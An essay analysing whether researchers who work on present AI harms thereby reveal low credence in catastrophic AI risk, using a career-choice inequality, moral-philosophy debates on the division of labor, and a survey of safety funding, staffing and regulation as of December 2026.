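Imagine a researcher who is free to choose and wants to do as much good as she can. She compares a career on present harms with a career on catastrophic risk, and the comparison involves six quantities:

- B is the good that an average worker does on present harms over a career, counted in lives saved or their equivalent.
- L is the loss in a catastrophe, counted in the same way.
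- p is the probability of that catastrophe if she stays out of the field.
- m is the share of the risk that one more average worker would remove.
- e_P is her skill at work on present harms, relative to an average worker in that field.
- e_X is her skill at work on catastrophic risk, again relative to an average worker there.

On present harms she can expect to do e_P × B of good. On catastrophic risk she can expect e_X × m × p × L. If she chooses present harms because that does more good, then the first product is larger than the second, and it follows that

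p < (e_P × B) / (e_X × m × L).

This sets only an upper limit on her credence. She may put p just below that limit or at one in a billion.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that B is 10 lives, L is 8 billion lives, m is one in ten million and e_P is 1. An average worker on catastrophic risk would then save m × L = 800 lives if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, and 800 × p in expectation. If the researcher would be as good at that work as the average person who does it, so that e_X is 1, her ceiling is 10/800, or 1.25 percent. Her choice to work on present harms would then be quite informative, because it would rule out the probabilities of 10 and 20 percent that some well-known people give.

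The ceiling rises to 25 percent if she would be only a twentieth as good as the average worker there, and to 125 percent if she would be a hundredth as good. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so in the second case we can't infer anything about p from her choice. She could be certain that catastrophe was coming and still do more good by suing landlords over tenant-screening software.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of e_P to e_X, her comparative advantage, so a low ceiling doesn't require her to be bad at work on catastrophic risk. A lawyer who is 20 times as effective as the average worker on present harms and average on catastrophic risk has the same 25 percent ceiling as someone with an e_P of 1 and an e_X of 0.05.

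With these inputs, a free agent who put the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent, the figure attributed to Khan, would be right to choose present harms if her skill there, relative to the field, was more than 12 times her skill at catastrophic risk. This seems plausible for an expert in competition law if the alternative is technical research, but harder to believe if the alternative is writing liability rules for AI developers.

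Every term in the comparison is the researcher's own estimate. If she underrates her ability to contribute, her ceiling will be higher than her talents justify, but her choice will still be sincere. If an observer calculates her ceiling using his own figure for m, the result will partly reflect his disagreement with her about whether safety work helps.

The inequality also holds only for someone who is trying to do the most good. Many people choose work because they enjoy it, because it pays, or because their own family suffered an injustice, and their choices set no upper limit on p.

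### Other beliefs that produce the same choice

An observer who sees a researcher choose present harms can't tell which term in the comparison was responsible. Low credence is the explanation that the observer has in mind, and it works through p. The other explanations raise or lower the ceiling:

| What the researcher believes | Change to the inputs | Ceiling on p |
|---|---|---|
| The starting case | none | 1.25% |
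| Safety work is much less effective | m is one in a hundred million | 12.5% |
| The people whom AI is harming now have a stronger claim | each life in B counts ten times | 12.5% |
| Work on present harms also lowers catastrophic risk | it removes half as much risk as a specialist's work | 2.5% |
| Safety work is much more effective | m is one in a hundred thousand | 0.0125% |
| Future generations count too | L is ten million billion lives | 0.000001% |

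The value of m depends on how effective safety work is. A researcher may think that nobody understands future systems well enough to make them safer today, or that companies will ignore whatever safety researchers find. She may also think the field is already crowded. In the ten-researcher example, the first person on an approach realizes half of its prospects and the tenth realizes about a thousandth. Each of these beliefs lowers m without making catastrophe less probable.

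Moral weights affect B and L. The ten-to-one weight in the table is a crude version of the prioritarian view that Bristow and colleagues attribute to AI ethics. Counting everyone who might live in the future has the opposite effect. It lowers the ceiling so much that someone who holds this view and still works on present harms would have to be nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen. The inference from work to belief probably seems intuitive largely because observers hold this view of the future and assume that everyone else does.

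Work on present harms may also reduce catastrophic risk. A lawyer who wins a case over a biased algorithm might establish that developers must test their systems before release, and those tests could later catch something worse. If c is the share of catastrophic risk that her ordinary work removes, the denominator of the ceiling becomes (e_X × m − c) × L. As c approaches e_X × m, the share she could remove by working on the risk directly, the ceiling rises without limit. If she would be only a twentieth as good as a specialist at that work, even a very small c would reach that point.

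Modest adjustments can raise the ceiling substantially because their effects multiply. Suppose a researcher thinks she would be half as good as the average safety worker, thinks safety work is half as effective as in the starting case, and gives present victims three times the weight. Together, these views raise the ceiling from 1.25 to 15 percent.

The table also contains the best case for the opposing side. The starting value of m is pessimistic, since it means that a thousand average workers would together remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk. If they could remove 1 percent of it, the ceiling would fall to about one in 8,000 for someone with average skills, and to 1.25 percent even for someone who would be a hundredth as good as a specialist. An observer can draw a strong conclusion from the researcher's choice if he believes safety work is this effective and knows that she believes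 it too, but usually he knows only his own opinion.

### People who decline to give a number

The ceiling assumes that the researcher assigns a probability to catastrophe. Some people think that nobody should rely on such a probability, at least for certain purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

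Forecasters can estimate a probability by generalizing from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past events similar to an AI catastrophe. They can also calculate it from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and its governance. Otherwise, they can ask people to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they differ by orders of magnitude.

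A forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be wildly wrong about extinction, so a good track record is weak evidence that an extinction estimate is accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. She would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet showing that she was the worse forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

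They object only to using extinction probabilities as grounds for public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision makers. Choosing a career is a private decision, so a researcher can estimate the probability of extinction and act on it without contradicting their argument.

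A researcher may refuse to settle on a single probability of catastrophe, p, in which case her choice of work can't reveal one. If she will say only that p lies somewhere between 0.01 and 20 percent, a ceiling of 1.25 percent inferred from her choice falls inside her range, and the choice doesn't show which part of the range she favors. A decision theorist might reply that she is acting as if p were below the ceiling. That describes her behavior correctly, but it assumes that she chooses by using a single probability, a method she rejects.

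Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the method when the stakes are enormous. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero makes it everyone's top priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. In the terms used above, the ceiling drops to zero as L grows without limit, which implies that every nurse and plumber who thinks extinction is even barely possible should be working to prevent it instead. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the calculation, however large p is.

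A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe, nobody can say that it is negligible. A researcher who declines to give a probability but dismisses every precaution as a waste of money is treating the risk as tiny, and an observer may fairly suspect that she believes it is. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by recommending policies that would be worthwhile across a range of estimates, even if the risk were negligible.

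They do have a view of the risk, however. They list several reasons why forecasts may be too high, call the typical view in the AI safety community "rather alarmist," and strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement. They also remark that Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would comfortably call techno-optimist, which would put that figure near 0.015 percent. They are discussing a label rather than making a forecast, but the remark suggests that people who oppose using these estimates in policy still have a sense of which ones are large.

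### Skills as past choices

The skill terms account for much of the rise in the ceiling, and a critic can object that skills are partly the result of earlier choices. A professor of discrimination law who would now be a hundredth as good at safety work as a specialist was once a student who could have trained in either field. If she had thought catastrophe likely at 22, the critic says, she would have acquired different skills. Her low e_X may be a product of her low credence in catastrophe, in which case it is circular to offer it as an alternative explanation for her choice of work.

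The objection is strong for students. A 22-year-old who is good at both law and mathematics has roughly equal prospects in the two fields, so with the starting inputs her ceiling is close to 1.25 percent. If she wants to do the most good and chooses to work on present harms, she probably either has a low credence in catastrophe or holds one of the other beliefs in the table.

The objection also applies to people in mid-career. Their lack of skills is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because they can retrain. Suppose a researcher with 30 working years left could spend five of them retraining and then be half as productive as the average safety worker. Over the 30 years she would achieve about 42 percent of what that average worker does, which gives a ceiling of 3 percent on her probability of catastrophe.

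But retraining means giving up work she already does well. If experience has made her five times as effective as the average worker on present harms, the ceiling on her probability of catastrophe, assuming the same retraining, is 15 percent instead of 3. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining can keep scientists from moving to the fields where they would be most useful. A mid-career researcher also risks having no talent for the new subject.

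A researcher's choice of field at 22 is also old evidence. Someone who started a doctorate on algorithmic bias in 2015 may never have considered working on catastrophic AI risk, and her decision reflects at most what she believed then. She may have raised her estimate of the probability of catastrophe several times since, while her skills are still in the field she trained in. The choices students have made since the 2023 extinction statement are more informative, as are institutional missions written since then.

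How much a researcher's choice of work reveals about her credence in catastrophe depends on how many people with a high credence would have made the same choice. Suppose an observer initially thinks that she is equally likely to have a low or a high credence, and that everyone with a low credence works on present harms. If 80 percent of comparable people with a high credence would also work on present harms because of their training, learning that she does so raises the observer's probability that her credence is low from 50 to about 56 percent. If only 20 percent would, it rises to about 83 percent. The 80 percent figure is probably closer to the truth for a senior discrimination lawyer, and the 20 percent figure for a gifted student who could have entered either field.

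## Whether the defense requires believing that others have the risk covered

Imagine a professor who studies fairness in hiring software. She openly puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks nobody competent is in charge of preventing one. She has tenure, knows her field well and plans to stay in it until she retires. Anyone who inferred from her work that she thought catastrophe very unlikely would be wrong. But it is less clear whether she can justify her choice of research by appealing to a division of labor when, as far as she can tell, nobody is doing the other part.

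That depends on which of four claims she is making:

| Version of the defense | What she claims | What she must believe about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Society spreads its effort over the dangers of AI sensibly, and my work is part of that | Enough competent people work on catastrophe, or any shortage will correct itself in time |
| Marginal contribution | If I switched fields, the world would lose more than it gained | Only how much one more person like her would add to what they do |
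| Role obligation | My office commits me to this task | Somebody else holds the office that covers the other task |
| Permission | Nobody has to do the most good she can | Nothing |

Khan's "not my job" sounds like a claim about a role, while "others are handling it" sounds like a claim about efficient allocation. In conversation, people mix the two. A speaker can claim that society is handling the risk, retreat to "I'm allowed to choose my own work" when asked who is handling it, and later return to the broader claim.

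### Efficient allocation

If society allocates its effort efficiently, moving people between fields would do no noticeable good. One reason to think it does so for AI would be that enough competent people, with enough authority, already work on catastrophic risk. The professor doesn't think they do, so she has to hope that shortages correct themselves.

Some divisions of labor correct their own shortages. When a city has too few electricians, their wages rise and more people train. For catastrophic risk the signals are much weaker, because an extinction has no victims to complain before it happens and academic credit is a poor guide to which disasters need averting. Governments and philanthropists can draw people in by paying for posts, as the British grants for AI security research do on a small scale. The professor would have to believe that enough of this money will arrive soon. Suppose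 that half of the 10 percent risk she believes in falls within the next ten years and that building a competent field takes fifteen. The correction would then come too late for at least half of that risk.

A shortage also corrects itself only if people respond to it. Higher wages produce more electricians only because some people take up the trade. If everyone who notices the lack of competent people stays in their current work because they expect the shortage to correct itself, it will persist.

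A milder form of the claim is about temperament. Nguyen (2025), in an outline of *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, a paper in progress with Olivia Bailey, contrasts the moral warrior for justice with the kind, empathetic person. He suggests that a society with both might reach better moral conclusions and be more effective in practice. Something similar may hold for people drawn to present injustice and people drawn to remote disasters. But the benefit would come from having both, so the idea offers little reassurance to someone who thinks the second group is missing or incompetent.

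### Marginal contribution

The defense does not require believing that others have the risk covered. AI ethics researchers can consistently hold that the risk is serious, that no one is addressing it, and that they still do more good by working on present harms, which they are trained to study. Similarly, a baker in a village that badly needs a surgeon can truthfully say that he does more good baking bread than attempting surgery.

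The professor can make the same kind of claim about herself. With the earlier illustrative figures for the value of a career, a credence of 10 percent is compatible with staying in her field if her comparative advantage there is more than eightfold.

Her belief that nobody competent is in charge could raise or lower the figure. Neglect usually makes an extra worker more valuable. If it doubled the effect of a career on catastrophic risk, she would need a sixteenfold advantage. But people who enter a field without institutions may achieve little. An inspector's report on a dangerous model has little effect if no agency has the power to act on it. So she needs a view of what other people are doing, but that view can be very pessimistic.

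Each researcher makes this calculation only for herself. If the work needs a critical mass, as in Kitcher's example, a university president or large funder who could move a whole group can't decide whether to do so by adding up the individual calculations.

### Role obligation

In political philosophy, the "division of moral labor" is a division between institutions and individuals. John Rawls held that principles of justice apply first to a society's major institutions, because a long series of separately fair bargains can add up to unfair conditions. If those institutions keep background conditions just, individuals may pursue their own ends, "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the necessary rules are in force (Rawls, quoted in Cheng's 2020 doctoral thesis).

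Thomas Nagel began with a conflict inside each person, who cares most about her own life but can also see that everyone else's matters just as much. Cohen's (1993) review of *Equality and Partiality* describes Nagel's solution as a moral division of labor, in which institutions meet the impartial demands and leave people room for their own projects. *Morality—and the State* (2022) quotes Nagel's description of the world he thought best, in which "the great bulk of impersonal claims were met by institutions".

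Samuel Scheffler gave the idea its fullest treatment, partly in *The Division of Moral Labour*, a 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé. He understands the division as a strategy for accommodating diverse values, with equality and justice belonging mainly to large institutions and the values of friendship and family mainly to personal life. He denies that it is an excuse for self-interest. In *Equality and Division*, Munoz-Dardé (2005) asked whether equality is valuable in itself, rather than defending the division.

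All three philosophers attach a condition to the individual's freedom. Porter (2011), reviewing Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, writes that Scheffler leaves individuals free to attend to their own relationships "when the basic structure is doing its job properly." The professor has just said that institutions are not doing their job on catastrophic AI risk, so she can't claim this freedom.

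Rawls, Nagel and Scheffler were writing about how a society shares out its benefits and burdens, so their arguments extend to catastrophic risk only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because the professor wants to keep doing one piece of public-spirited work instead of another, not to spend time with her friends. The division of labor also has critics even where institutions work well. Cheng considers someone who pays her taxes and gives part of her remaining income to the poor. Scheffler's view seems to imply that her gift has no bearing on whether her society is just, and Cheng sees no good reason to separate personal conduct from justice so sharply.

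Professional ethics has a stricter version of this argument. *Reasonable Partiality in Professional Ethics* (2005) discusses the idea that professionals have a duty, as well as a right, to attend almost exclusively to their own clients. A defense lawyer may argue only one side because a prosecutor argues the other and a judge decides. Without a prosecutor, the trial can't serve its purpose. The lawyer still mustn't betray her client, but she can no longer assume that doing her job well is enough.

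The professor is in a similar position. She still has to teach, supervise her doctoral students and finish the project a funder has paid for. But tenure lets her choose her next topic, and she can't say that doing her job well is all anyone could ask of her, because that would be true only if someone else held the other job.

Whether the researcher must then fill the gap herself depends on what individuals owe when the responsible institution is failing or doesn't exist, which Valentini examines in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*. Rawls held that people have a natural duty to support just institutions and to "further just arrangements not yet established," as long as the burden on oneself is not too great. Valentini argues that this duty demands surprisingly little in the worst circumstances, because one may do nothing if so few people will do their share that one's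 own contribution would be pointless. On this view, justice can require someone to do more than her fair share only if a contract or role obliges her to.

One of Valentini's examples is a university with such rigid job descriptions that nobody may cover for an absent colleague, so classes get canceled and students wait for their marks. She thinks the staff owe it to the students to work for better contracts. Her approach suggests that if society has no competent body for catastrophic AI risk, individuals should help create one before trying to do its work themselves.

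Valentini places most of what remains under beneficence, the duty to use one's own resources for the good of others. Nobody can demand such help as a right, although refusing it can still be wrong. That fits the professor's case fairly well. Future victims of a catastrophe have no claim to her career in particular, but she may be wrong to ignore them entirely.

### When everyone expects someone else to act

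Besides binding people, roles make it clear to everyone else who will act. Without them, sensible people can all wait for each other. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this as a game. Any one of N people can provide a benefit b to everyone in the group, herself included, by giving up something worth c, which is less than b. If nobody does, nobody gets anything. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that one phone call would deal with, but that nobody reports because everybody believes someone else will.

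The best choice here depends on what the others do, unlike in many social traps, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where one choice is best regardless. A person should call if she knows that nobody else will, but not if she knows that someone else will.

Suppose that the players are all alike and can't talk to each other. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, they all act with the same probability, and none of them could do better by changing it. Call the probability that a given person waits q. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless the other N − 1 people all wait too, so she expects b × (1 − q^(N−1)). The two must be equal, or everyone would prefer one of them, and it follows that q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N people wait is therefore

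q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the burden of acting equals a fifth of the benefit, each of two people acts 80 percent of the time, and nobody acts 4 percent of the time. In a group of ten, each person acts only 16 percent of the time, and nobody acts about 17 percent of the time. In a group of a hundred, nobody acts close to 20 percent of the time. Larger groups fail more often, even though one volunteer would always be enough. Diekmann points out that the payoffs are poor. Each of the ten expects 80 percent of the benefit, no more than she would get by always acting herself. If they drew lots to choose one person to act, they would average 98 percent.

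The game is a bad model of a career, because no single volunteer can prevent an AI catastrophe and the problem probably needs thousands of people for many years. The game fits smaller acts much better, such as reporting a dangerous flaw or telling a minister that no agency is responsible for a certain risk. Even with these acts, people who care about others should do better than the figures above suggest, because they count the benefit to everyone. If c is a thousandth of b, the probability that nobody acts stays below one in a thousand, however large the group is.

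But those figures hold only if everyone judges the others correctly. If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit, a person will wait whenever she is more than 80 percent sure that someone else will act. If all ten people are that sure, perhaps because each sees nine calm colleagues, nobody acts.

Part of the trouble is that the word "expect" is ambiguous. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) distinguishes between expecting people to do something, in the sense that they ought to, and predicting that they will. Someone can start with the reasonable thought that governments ought to handle catastrophic risk and, without any new evidence, come to believe that they are handling it.

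An assigned role solves the problem if somebody fills it. When a lifeguard is on duty, swimmers needn't wonder which of them should attempt a rescue, but if the lifeguard's chair is empty, they may wait longer than they would have with no chair there. Similarly, someone who read the British AI institute's 2023 plan but missed its 2025 change of remit would still think it was testing models for discrimination.

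The professor believes that the chair is empty, so she has no excuse for waiting. Her own calm and silence may also help reassure everyone else.

### Permission

The researcher can drop all claims about the system and say that she is entitled to choose her own work. Most people accept something like this. Only a very demanding morality, such as strict consequentialism, requires everyone to always do whatever has the best results. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe the more usual view that people have "generous leeway" to decide which ends to pursue. On this view, people have a duty to help others only if the sacrifice is small enough and the stakes for the others are very high.

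*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) makes a different objection to demanding theories. It argues that the problem is mainly how much they make each person responsible for, rather than how much she must sacrifice or whether that sacrifice is fair. The professor could then object to being held responsible for catastrophe at all, not just to years of retraining.

Berkey (2012) makes the opposing case in *Against Moderate Morality*, writing about poverty. He thinks most well-off people believe that it ought to be remedied, "just not by me". This belief is consistent, since the duty might belong to the government or the very rich. But Berkey argues that a collective duty to end an injustice can only consist of individual duties, and that shifting nearly all of them onto the super-rich doesn't work. Likewise, if the professor thinks society must act on a 10 percent risk, some people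 must have a duty to act, and she owes an explanation of why she isn't one of them.

The researcher has a better answer than the people Berkey has in mind, who spend their money on themselves, because she already devotes her working life to helping people whom software has wrongly shut out of jobs. If anyone is permitted to leave a grave problem to others, she should be.

An awkward result is that if every qualified person uses this permission, nobody attends to the risk and none of them has done wrong. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a similar case from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which a single mother named Sandy faces homelessness although her landlord, the developer and everyone else around her behave acceptably. They suggest looking higher up, for instance at a local government that should have provided affordable housing. Similarly, if hundreds of researchers permissibly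 choose other work, the fault may lie with governments that never paid for posts for working on the risk.

The permission to choose one's own work also applies only to individuals. It exists because a person has one life and cares about particular things in it, which isn't true of a ministry. Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, argues that for institutions the stakes of beneficence are often so high that justice doesn't typically outweigh it. This goes against a common assumption in political philosophy that justice comes first, and many philosophers would resist it. But both sides are arguing about how institutions should weigh values, so the professor can't appeal to a personal freedom to choose work when advising a research council on what to fund first.

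### Taking up the slack

The professor might add that other people have failed to do their share and that she shouldn't have to compensate for them. In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) examines cases in which many agents can avert a harm together, each knows her fair share, and some don't do theirs. His examples are rescues, world poverty, fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gases. He argues that justice doesn't require the others to make up the difference. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska report his reasoning, the shirkers are moral agents and remain responsible for what they leave undone.

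The standard test expands a case by the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, ten adults are standing on the shore, and nine of the adults walk away. Almost everyone thinks the last adult should keep pulling children out for as long as she can. Miller doesn't deny this, but he calls her duty humanitarian, not a duty of justice. Liam Murphy, another defender of fair shares, holds that beneficence is a collective duty and that each person owes only her part of it, though he allows that some emergencies may be exceptions.

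Kugelberg and Stemplowska find fixed shares hard to defend. If adults arrive at the pond twenty seconds apart, there is no natural moment to divide the children among them. And if one adult quickly saved all ten, the other nine would still seem to owe a rescue each, even though no child was left to save. Bajaj (2019) adds in *The weight of fairness* that refusing to take up the slack would often show "callous disregard" for people in dire need.

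Anja Karnein defends a duty to take up the slack, though she agrees that it is unfair. What the last adult owes the children is separate from what the ten adults owe each other. Finley is inclined to agree that the unfairness doesn't weaken the duty. It counts against the shirkers, for example in working out what compensation they owe. In his view, they wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the people who have to cover for them.

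His real-world example is migrant rescue in the Mediterranean. In 2013, more than three hundred people died when a migrant boat sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa. Italy began a naval rescue program that reportedly saved about 200,000 people in a year, then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The EU's border agency replaced the program with one that critics accused of concentrating on border control, and thousands of people a year continued to die or disappear. Italy had a legitimate complaint about fairness, but settling it did not rescue the people at sea.

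Nobody has divided up the work of preventing AI catastrophe, so the professor can't easily tell whether she has done her share. If catastrophic risk is a separate task, she has contributed nothing to it, and even a defender of fair shares would expect something from her. If the task is to reduce the harms of AI in general, a whole career spent on hiring software is surely more than her share. The second way of defining the task seems more reasonable, since nobody expects a full-time firefighter to work hospital shifts as well.

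On that count, Miller and Murphy would excuse her from further duties of justice or beneficence, with their exceptions for humanitarian need and emergencies. Karnein and Finley would ask for more, though Finley deliberately leaves open how much more and limits the duty to rescues that are not too burdensome. The last adult at the pond also knows that each trip saves a child, while the professor would give up useful work for a small and uncertain effect on a 10 percent risk. So both sides of this debate could accept her decision to stay in her field. The disagreement matters more in practice for smaller things she might do.

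### What someone who sees a gap owes

A middle position is that someone who sees a gap may stay in her field but should take the easy steps that would help close it. She should acknowledge the gap when the subject comes up, and she should not oppose competent people who try to fill it. For the professor, this might mean two sentences in a public lecture, an honest answer to a journalist, and a fair reading of a grant proposal from a colleague in AI safety, which together would take her a few hours a year.

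Several of the views above support this. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think a duty to help arises when the burden is small and the stakes are very high, as they are here. Saying that a competent body is missing is also a small way of furthering an arrangement "not yet established". And her word may count for more than a safety researcher's, because she gains nothing if the money goes to catastrophe prevention.

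The duty not to obstruct also follows from consistency. Someone who declines a task because it is another person's job can't also object to anyone having that job. The professor may still oppose a particular safety bill, such as one that shields AI companies from discrimination suits, and compete with safety researchers for grants. But she can't decently tell a hiring committee that catastrophic risk is a fantasy while privately giving it a 10 percent chance.

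The position sets only a minimum, which rises with a person's influence. The professor has to give the risk just two sentences in a lecture, which a critic might call absurdly little given her own estimate of a one in ten chance of disaster. But a dean who shares her beliefs might be able to create a post in AI safety with little personal sacrifice, and an adviser to a minister might get a responsible official appointed. Both would owe much more than a lecturer who is unknown outside her department.

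On the other hand, speaking up may harm the professor. Her colleagues might conclude that she has sided with the AI companies, which could end her career if she is young and doesn't have tenure. She might also believe that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. If so, she thinks raising the subject would hurt them as well as herself, and her duty to raise it is weaker. Her duty to answer truthfully when someone asks weakens much less. She can say that nobody competent is in charge and add that this is no reason to neglect biased hiring.

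A fairness researcher who thinks nobody is working on catastrophic risk might also be mistaken, since she may not know the people who are. Before claiming there is a gap, she should email someone who works on the subject and ask. The same applies to a safety researcher who is convinced that nobody is checking welfare algorithms for bias. That person, too, may keep working on loss of control, but should likewise be honest with fairness researchers and not obstruct their work.

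### A verdict on each version

The professor's safest defense is that she is permitted to choose to work on present harms. This justifies her career whether or not others have the risk covered, but it doesn't excuse misleading anyone about a gap in that coverage, and it doesn't support any claim about what the public should prioritize.

The marginal version of the defense can support a stronger conclusion, that her staying is good as well as allowed. It holds if her comparative advantage is as large as she thinks, even if catastrophic risk is badly neglected. She should be ready to drop it if a funder offers to move a whole group.

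Role obligation is a weak reason for a tenured professor to focus on present harms if she thinks nobody else is covering the risk. It is a much stronger reason for an agency lawyer, who has to follow the statute whether or not anyone else is covering it. But neither can treat her role as her whole responsibility if she believes nobody is.

The professor can't sincerely appeal to efficient allocation as long as she thinks that nobody competent is in charge and that help won't come in time. It is the only version of the defense that could reassure the public as well as justify the individual, and the only one that requires others to have the risk adequately covered or to be on course to cover it before the danger arrives. A colleague who shared her 10 percent estimate but trusted the safety institutes more could sincerely appeal to it, and whether that colleague was right would depend on what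 those institutes can do.

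## Whether others do cover catastrophic AI risk

Trusting the safety institutes is reasonable if catastrophic AI risk is adequately covered. Money and staff make the work possible, the law determines who can act on the findings, and tests of models give some idea of how much risk remains. As of December 2026, these four measures lead to rather different conclusions about whether the coverage is adequate.

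### Money

Funders outside the AI companies gave between $110 million and $130 million to AI safety worldwide in 2024, according to *Closing the Gap*, an essay by the blogger bradleclerc on how money divides the two fields. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The essay puts Open Philanthropy's share at about 60 percent, although the dollar figures in the essay suggest closer to half. Open Philanthropy was on track to give more than $130 million in 2025. Because AI safety depends so much on Moskovitz's money, the field could shrink quickly if he decided to stop funding it.

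On the other side, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a $500 million, five-year initiative to give people a stake in the future of AI. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, slightly less than outside funders gave to AI safety in 2024. bradleclerc's figure of about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety compares Humanity AI's five-year total with a single year of Open Philanthropy's spending.

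Some of the money will go to work that few people would call AI ethics, since Humanity AI covers democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. By May 2026 its pooled fund had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The foundations presumably count their own grants toward the $500 million too, but they have not published a breakdown, so the total is better evidence of what they intend to spend than of what they have spent.

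Universities, government agencies and smaller foundations also fund work on present harms, and there seems to be no reliable total, so the philanthropic figures can't show which field has more funding. They do make it hard to argue that donors give generously to work on catastrophic risk and leave little for present harms, a claim that was more plausible before Humanity AI.

Both sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power in a list of criticisms of the company. Outside grants for AI safety in 2024 were about one four-thousandth of that. The comparison is rough, because the deals presumably run for years and the companies also pay for safety research from budgets they don't publish.

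Money for this work may soon be less scarce. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic has contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 percent of the whole company, it would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation Axios mentions for the planned share sale. If the fund spent even a small fraction of that on catastrophic risk, the amount would exceed everything outside funders gave in 2024.

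### People

A public count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organizations, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy.

These totals depend heavily on the definition of AI safety. The count includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both better known for work on present harms. It also includes 25 at a Cambridge research center where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. But it omits several Chinese institutes and many academics who work on safety without using the label. The true number could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

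There is no comparable count for AI ethics. The 208 rights bodies on the EU's list surely employ more people than the whole AI safety field, but most of them spend little time on AI. Counting them all as AI ethics staff would be as misleading as counting everyone at an AI company as safety staff.

Olson (March 2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people whose job is to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her complaint covers errors and damage to users' mental health as well as more distant dangers, so quoting her only as evidence that catastrophic risk is neglected would leave out that she thinks present harms are neglected too.

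Safety research is growing, but more slowly than the companies whose systems it studies. The number of technical safety researchers has risen by about 21 percent a year, enough to roughly double in four years. By comparison, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

### Who may inspect or stop a model

Government institutes that test advanced AI, such as the British AI Security Institute, rely on companies' cooperation. The British institute can warn a minister about a dangerous model but has no legal power to take it off the market.

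The European Commission has more authority. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Articles 92 and 93, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

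The Commission can order a recall only of models on the EU market, so a recall may come too late. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise inside a company, often long before it releases the model. A recall also does little about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

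The United States has state laws, executive action and proposals. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) cover the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the proposals in Congress.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
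| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in New York, and yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Federal pre-release framework | Voluntary, under an executive order of June 2026 | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release |
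| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposals, none of them law | A federal regulator, official evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

The state laws mainly require companies to document how they manage risk and to report failures. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could comply fully without knowing how to control a system much more capable than its staff. The law also defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than people who worry about extinction do. A single incident can qualify if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

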